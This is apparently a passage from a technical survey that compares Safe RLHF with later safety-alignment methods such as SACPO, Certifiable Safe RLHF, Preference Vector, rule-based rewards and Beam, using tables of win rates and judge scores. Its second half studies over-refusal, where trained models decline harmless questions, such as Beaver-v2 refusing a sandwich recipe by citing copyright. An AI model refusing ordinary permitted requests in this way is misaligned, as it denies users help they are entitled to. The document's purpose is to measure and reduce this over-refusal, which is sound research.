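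The weight of 30 comes from an experiment in which Pandit and colleagues compared a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. With the varying weight, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones, remained unsafe. With the fixed weight, every response counted as safe, but helpfulness dropped a lot. They attribute the unsafe responses to the instability of changing multipliers. But the varying weight never exceeded a third of the fixed one, so the experiment may only show that a stronger penalty makes a model safer.

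The drop in helpfulness conflicts with the theory, in which a weight that is too high does no harm. A likely reason is that training moves in finite steps while the nominally fixed weight switches between 0 and 30. When the average cost is even slightly above the threshold, the weight is 30, and one update can push the cost well below the threshold. The weight is then 0 until the reward slowly pulls the cost back up. The model therefore spends much of its training being more cautious than the threshold requires.

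### Human ratings of Certifiable Safe RLHF

Human evaluators compared the finished model with three others on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreak prompts. A tie counts as half a win:

| Opponent | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO | 57% | 51% |

The lead over Safe RLHF in harmlessness is clear, with 677 wins and 455 losses. The lead over SACPO, 554 to 509, could easily be due to chance. Against P-SACPO, 948 of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

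Pandit and colleagues trained models with each combination of penalty method and cost model to separate their effects. With Safe RLHF's cost model, replacing the adaptive multiplier with the rectified penalty raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 70.3%. With the new cost model, the same change raised it from 75.3% to 93.6%, and the share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 65.6% to 90.3%.

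This is the most direct evidence that a fixed penalty can beat an adaptive multiplier, but the large gain with the new cost model may be due more to the multiplier's settings. Safe RLHF's learning rate suits costs that range over tens of points. At the first round's settings, a violation of 5 doubles the multiplier in about 10 updates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost can exceed a threshold of 0.5 by at most 0.5, and doubling the multiplier then takes about 100 updates. Unless Pandit and colleagues retuned the learning rate for this run, the multiplier would have hardly moved from its starting value, and the adaptive penalty would have been far weaker than the fixed one.

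On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the new cost model classed 106 of Certifiable Safe RLHF's responses as safe and only 22 of Safe RLHF's. The human ratings above are better evidence because the raters, unlike the cost model, had no part in the training.

### Reruns of Safe RLHF on other models

Most of these papers test Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B or use the released Beaver models. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reran Safe RLHF on three newer base models in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. One of their comparison methods, Reward Soup, also uses PPO but has no multiplier. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters.

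Preference Vector uses DPO to train a helpful model and a deliberately unhelpful one, then subtracts the second model's parameters from the first's. It does the same with a harmless and a harmful model, and adds both differences to the starting model. The developer can scale each difference after training, so changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't require a new run.

Three judges scored the results. The Beaver models rated helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o rated both again, and Perspective API, a tool that detects toxic language, rated harmfulness. Higher scores are better except in the last column:

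| Base model | Method | Helpful (Beaver) | Harmless (Beaver) | Helpful (GPT-4o) | Harmless (GPT-4o) | Harmful (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 | 0.065 |
| | Reward Soup | 0.46 | 4.76 | 5.55 | 8.65 | 0.058 |
| | Preference Vector | 1.39 | 3.59 | 5.64 | 7.89 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.069 |
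| | Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.066 |
| | Preference Vector | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 | 0.043 |
| | Reward Soup | −1.81 | 2.90 | 4.90 | 8.70 | 0.044 |
| | Preference Vector | 1.34 | 2.47 | 4.97 | 7.36 | 0.047 |

Safe RLHF was competitive on the two Llama models but did badly on Mistral-7B, where both judges of helpfulness gave it by far the lowest score. GPT-4o still rated the Mistral model's responses highly for harmlessness, so training seems to have reduced helpfulness in exchange for safety. Liang and colleagues kept most of Dai and colleagues' settings, which were chosen for Alpaca-7B, so Safe RLHF may need new settings for each base model. This would weaken one of the main arguments for an adaptive multiplier, that the developer doesn't have to search for a weight.

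Reward Soup averages two models, while Safe RLHF adjusts a multiplier throughout training. In these runs, Reward Soup did about as well as Safe RLHF on the Llama models and better on Mistral-7B, and GPT-4o rated it more harmless on all three.

Safe RLHF-V's win rates of about 70% suggest that the approach also works for models that take images as well as text. They provide little evidence about whether adapting the penalty helps, because the multiplier stayed at its cap for a long stretch of the published run.

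### Why the results do not add up to a ranking

The main results, side by side, are:

| Model | Judge | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v3, from Alpaca-7B | Human annotators | Alpaca-7B | Harmful responses down from 53.08% to 2.45% |
| C-DPO (λ = 0.4), from Llama-2-7B | Beaver reward and cost models | Beaver-v1 | Reward 4.26 against 0.39; cost −0.58 against −11.64 |
| SACPO, from Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | Safe RLHF models | Higher win rates against Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and safety |
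| SafeDPO, from Alpaca-7B | Cost model and GPT | Safe RLHF, SACPO and DPO variants | Almost all responses safe, but more conservative |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Human evaluators | Safe RLHF | Win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness |
| Safe RLHF, from Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | Reward Soup | Helpfulness 3.40 against 4.90; harmlessness 8.47 against 8.70 |

These comparisons don't establish that every later method beats Safe RLHF, because "Safe RLHF" is a different model in different rows. Sometimes it is a released Beaver model, and sometimes it is a rerun by researchers who had more reason to tune their own method. Most of the base models are also 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the change in Safe RLHF's performance between Llama and Mistral shows how much the results depend on the base model.

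The judges rank the methods differently even when they score identical responses. On both Llama models, Perspective API rated Safe RLHF the most harmful of the five methods that Liang and colleagues tested, while the Beaver cost model put it first or second for harmlessness. On Mistral-7B, Perspective API rated Safe RLHF the least harmful, while the cost model rated it less harmless than Preference Vector. The judges may both be right, because toxic wording is different from dangerous content, but a method's rank can depend on which judge a paper uses. The Beaver cost model is a particularly awkward judge because it, or a closely related model, also helped to train several of the models it scores.

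The models also trade off helpfulness and harmlessness differently. C-DPO, with an average cost of −0.58, is much less cautious than Beaver-v1, at −11.64, and a higher reward at a higher cost does not show that a training method is better. A fair comparison would require training the same starting model with each method to the same average cost or rate of harmful responses, and then comparing helpfulness.

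## Whether the trained models refuse too much

A model can meet a limit on harm by declining more requests, including harmless ones. In Safe RLHF, only the helpfulness reward discourages this, because refusals don't count towards the limit. In the extreme, training could produce a model that declines nearly every request.

### The argument for blanket refusal, and the reply

Consider a single harmless question. Suppose that refusing it loses Δr points of reward and saves Δc points of cost. Refusing then gets the higher combined score when

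λΔc > Δr

If refusing a question about drug doses lowers reward by 3 points and cost by 2, refusing scores higher than answering once λ exceeds 1.5. If refusing a cooking question lowers reward by the same 3 points but cost by only 0.1, λ would have to exceed 30. As λ rises, the policy should therefore refuse questions that sound dangerous or that it answers badly first, and ordinary ones only later.

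If no policy can meet the threshold, λ keeps rising and eventually exceeds all of these values. In Safe RLHF, the reward's share of the combined weight is 1/(1 + λ), so at λ = 99 helpfulness gets 1% of the weight.

Even then, refusal isn't certain, because Safe RLHF's KL penalty grows along with λ and continues to hold the policy near the starting model. Putting the combined score into the formula for the best policy shows that training multiplies the odds of refusing by

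exp[(λΔc − Δr) / ((β/2)(1 + λ))]

As λ grows, the factor by which the odds of refusal increase approaches exp(2Δc/β), where Δc is how much refusing lowers the cost score. With β = 0.1 and Δc = 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that initially refuses 0.1% of cooking questions ends up refusing 0.7%. With Δc = 0.5, the odds rise 22,000-fold and the model refuses 96%. (The conference version of the loss halves the exponent.) Blanket refusal thus requires both a very high multiplier and a cost model that scores refusals noticeably below ordinary answers.

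Dai and colleagues reply that λ falls once the average cost meets the threshold, which stops training from pushing harmlessness too far. This works if the policy can meet the threshold while still answering most harmless questions, and if training then lasts long enough for the reward to restore answers to harmless questions the policy had started refusing. It fails if the policy can meet the threshold only by refusing harmless questions, as happened at the strictest thresholds in the example with two kinds of prompt.

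The reply can also fail if the policy has almost stopped answering, because PPO reinforces only responses that the policy produces. If a model answers one such question in a thousand, only about one in eight batches of 128 responses will contain a helpful answer.

Even when the reply holds, it rules out only blanket refusal. A multiplier that works as intended can still leave some over-refusal. If the limit still binds at the end of training, λ settles above zero, and the policy tends to refuse harmless questions for which Δr/Δc is below λ.

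### How the Beaver cost model scores refusals

The argument assumes that a response to a harmless question gets a lower cost if it is a refusal. RewardBench, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), provides a way to check. It gives a scoring model a prompt with two responses, one of which people have verified as better, and counts how often the model gives that response the better score. Random choice would be right half the time.

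Some of the prompts come from XSTest. Like OR-Bench, it mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look dangerous, so a model that refuses everything handles the harmful prompts perfectly but fails on the harmless ones.

RewardBench includes the cost model and the reward model released with Beaver-v1. These are the percentages of pairs in which each scored the better response higher, where a lower cost evidently counts as a better score:

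| Prompts | Better response | Cost model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (100) | Refusal | 99.0 | 3.0 |
| Offensive requests (100) | Refusal | 100.0 | 28.0 |
| XSTest, harmful (154) | Refusal | 99.4 | 15.6 |
| Do Not Answer (136) | Refusal | 76.5 | 19.1 |
| XSTest, harmless (250) | Answer | 35.2 | 78.8 |

On the harmless XSTest prompts, the cost model ranked the refusal above the answer about 65% of the time. Only three of the other models that Lambert and colleagues list did worse on these prompts, all of them small Qwen chat models. The reward model ranked the refusal above the answer about 21% of the time.

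A policy that could choose only between the two responses in each pair would refuse about 21% of the harmless XSTest prompts without any penalty and about 65% with an extremely high multiplier. The cost model therefore pushes towards over-refusal on prompts that look dangerous, though even with that multiplier the policy would still answer about a third of them.

When both responses are harmless, a cost model may reasonably prefer the refusal, because it ranks responses by harmlessness alone. Still, one preference model built on Llama 3 did well on both kinds of prompt, choosing correctly for 96.1% of the harmful XSTest prompts and 96.4% of the harmless ones.

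These percentages show only which response scores higher, not by how much, so they cannot show how high λ must be before a refusal wins. RewardBench also tests scoring models, not the chatbots trained with them. The XSTest counts that Pandit and colleagues give for Safe RLHF likewise measure how accurate the cost model's labels are, not how often the policy refused.

### What the released models refuse

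Evidence about the chatbots themselves comes from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, the SACPO paper, which reports that Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 often refused even ordinary questions. It prints their answers to four:

| Question | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool music from the 1920s | Answers | Declines, citing copyright | Answers |
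| A recipe for a Bolivian sandwich | Answers | Declines, citing copyright | Declines because the dish is traditionally made at home |
| Extinct species of bears | Answers | Declines, citing a lack of reliable sources | Answers |
| Why many scientists do not believe in God or Satan | Answers | Declines because the question is religious | Declines because the question is too broad |

Most of these excuses have nothing to do with harm. Beaver-v2 may have learned a general style of declining that the cost model scored well, and it then produces whatever reason seems to fit. Models that do answer can still be wrong. Beaver-v1's list of extinct bears includes the polar bear and the giant panda, neither of which is extinct.

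Four examples cannot establish a refusal rate, especially since researchers with a competing method chose them, but they do show that excessive refusal is not limited to questions that sound dangerous.

The stricter threshold is an obvious suspect, because Dai and colleagues trained Beaver-v1 with a threshold of 0 and the later two models with −3. But Beaver-v3 had the same threshold as Beaver-v2 and answered two of the questions that Beaver-v2 declined. Other changes between the first two rounds could also have increased refusals:

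- Dai and colleagues added prompts from attacks on the previous model.
- They cut the weight of the supervised loss on ordinary instructions from 8 to 2.
- The KL penalty no longer pulled the policy towards Alpaca-7B, which answers readily, but towards Beaver-v1.

The supervised loss cannot be the full explanation, because its weight fell again, to 1, for Beaver-v3. Without runs that change one setting at a time, we cannot tell how much the threshold contributed.

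The SACPO paper offers a cleaner test of what a heavier harm penalty does, because its safety stage used several fixed values of λ. These are the models' win rates against Alpaca-7B, with helpfulness judged on harmless prompts and harmlessness on attack prompts:

| Model | λ | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| SACPO | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
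| SACPO | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Beaver-v1 | Adaptive | 59.6% | 69.2% |

Helpfulness on harmless prompts fell steadily as λ rose. Raising the penalty from λ = 4 to λ = 10 made the model less helpful without making it any safer. With 129 prompts, each helpfulness figure has a margin of error of about eight points, but the overall trend is clear.

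Even at λ = 10, the model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness more often than it lost, as did Beaver-v1. A model that refused nearly everything could not have done this. Training for safety alone also gave a helpfulness win rate of 60.5%. A strong harm penalty thus need not produce blanket refusal. Except for Beaver-v1, however, these models were trained on fixed pairs of responses. PPO may be more prone to excessive refusal because it lets a policy find new ways to lower its cost score.

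### Why training on harmful prompts affects harmless ones

The argument about λ concerns the scores that responses to harmless questions receive. A model can also start refusing harmless questions because training it to refuse harmful ones changes parameters it uses for both.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, analyse over-refusal in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written responses. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they measured gradients, which show how a training example would change the model's parameters. Harmful prompts paired with refusals had very similar gradients, so their effects add up.

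For harmless prompts that look dangerous, Chen and colleagues computed the gradient from training on a helpful answer (g_help) and the gradient from training on a refusal (g_refuse). The gradients of the harmful prompts were more similar to g_refuse than to g_help.

To see what follows, let m be the log-probability of refusing such a prompt minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. A training step of size η on harmful prompts with average gradient g_harm changes m by about

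η (g_refuse · g_harm − g_help · g_harm)

where the dots are dot products, which are larger when two gradients point in similar directions. With made-up dot products of 0.5 and 0.2 and a step size of 0.01, m rises by 0.003. If these values stayed the same for 1,000 steps, m would rise by 3, making refusal about 20 times as likely relative to the helpful answer. All of the training labels could be correct and this would still happen.

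The model's internal representations may add to the difficulty. In plots, the representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were visibly separate at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. The plots are weaker evidence than the gradients because they keep only a few dimensions and can hide differences.

To reduce over-refusal, Chen and colleagues propose GOAL, which trains on harmful prompts, plainly benign prompts and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It finds the main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients and removes them from the lookalikes' gradients. A second term in the loss pushes the representations of the harmful prompts and the lookalikes apart. They report relative gains over the next-best method of up to 14.03% in reducing over-refusal and 1.20% in safety.

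GOAL leaves the harmful prompts' own gradients unchanged, because weakening them might make the model less safe. The pull in the formula therefore remains, and the projection only prevents the lookalikes' gradients from moving the model along the same directions.

PPO also updates a model through gradients of log-probabilities, so a similar pull could occur in Safe RLHF. A higher multiplier would probably strengthen it by putting more weight on learning to refuse harmful prompts. Such a pull would cause over-refusal even with a perfect cost model, but the analysis does not cover reinforcement learning.

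### Harmless prompts and competing rewards

The simplest remedy is to include harmless prompts in training, since refusing them loses reward. Safe RLHF includes about 1,500 prompts unrelated to safety in each round, but Beaver-v2 still refused ordinary questions, so this is evidently not always enough. Han goes further by adding a separate constraint on over-refusal, with its own budget.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) proposes a remedy for over-refusal in models that reason before they answer. Kim and Kumar gave four such models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning rarely explored how to comply, and when it did turn harmful, the final answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar think that reasoning about safety often only confirms a decision the model has already made. A model that refuses at the first sign of danger may never notice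 that an ambiguous request has an innocent reading.

Their method rewards the two parts of a response to a harmful prompt for opposite things:

reward for the reasoning = min(harm score of the reasoning, 0.3)

reward for the answer = 1 − harm score of the answer

A moderation tool assigns the harm score, from 0 to 1. The policy gets the highest reward when it reasons about how it might comply and then answers safely. The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive for extremely harmful reasoning. On harmless prompts, the reward measures only helpfulness. Kim and Kumar include these prompts to keep the policy from learning to refuse everything, since refusal would otherwise always be a good answer.

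At first, training added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. The reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response solved this. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its class and size, and it performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method.

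This approach gives both rewards a fixed weight of one, so it has no harm limit or multiplier. A drawback is that the reasoning may contain harmful details that a developer would have to hide from users.

### How OpenAI and Reflection describe their safety training

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method developed at OpenAI. They warn that a model can become overly cautious when annotators rank responses without precise instructions. In their method, a language model instead checks each response against short statements, such as "contains an apology" or "complies with the request". The reward is

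total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a feature based on the probability that statements are true and each w is a weight. Researchers fit the weights so that the total ranks a set of artificial responses in the order that their written policy demands. For a harmful request, a short refusal without moralising ranks highest. For a harmless one, the worst outcome is failing to comply. The training prompts include borderline requests, such as classifying a harmful text without producing new harmful content.

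Mu and colleagues evaluate the trained models with an F1 score that combines safety and usefulness, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, the one trained on human safety rankings scored 91.7, and the one trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8. Training on human rankings therefore produced a worse balance of safety and usefulness than no safety training. The models trained with rule-based rewards and human rankings were about equally safe, so most of the gap between their scores comes from over-refusal. If both were perfectly safe, their scores would correspond to usefulness of about 94% and 85%, respectively.

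The fitted weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Researchers then evaluate the model and may change how they fit the weights before training again. This manual adjustment between runs is similar to what a Lagrange multiplier does automatically during a run.

A more recent account comes from the AI company Reflection, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. During the reinforcement learning stage of its safety training, another model judges each response by a simple rule:

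| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers | Refuses or redirects |
| Harmful | Refuses or redirects | Answers |

Beam became more cautious even though this rule counts every needless refusal as a failure. During reinforcement learning, its rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next stage trained the final model to imitate two teachers, one trained for general capabilities and the other for safety. This partly reversed both changes: the refusal rate fell by 4.4% and the answer rate rose by 9.9%. If these changes compound, refusals of harmful requests rose by about 3.5% over the two stages and answers to harmless ones fell by about 1.6%. In Reflection's own tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

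One explanation is the mix of prompts. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a policy that refused every safety task would pass 83% of them. If a request's features are equally common among harmful and harmless tasks, the request has an 83% chance of being harmful, and refusing is more likely to be correct. Answering is more likely to be correct only if the features are more than five times as common among harmless tasks as among harmful ones. Refusing every request would still be a bad strategy overall, because safety tasks have only a 5% weight in this stage's training mixture.

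Neither account describes an adaptive multiplier. OpenAI's researchers fit their weights before training, and Reflection uses a fixed scoring rule with a fixed share of safety tasks. Two accounts are little evidence of what other developers do.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* also suggests that over-refusal depends on a model's size. In an early version, enlarging the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The Beaver models have only 7 billion parameters, so some of their needless refusals may come from a limited ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, regardless of the multiplier's effect.
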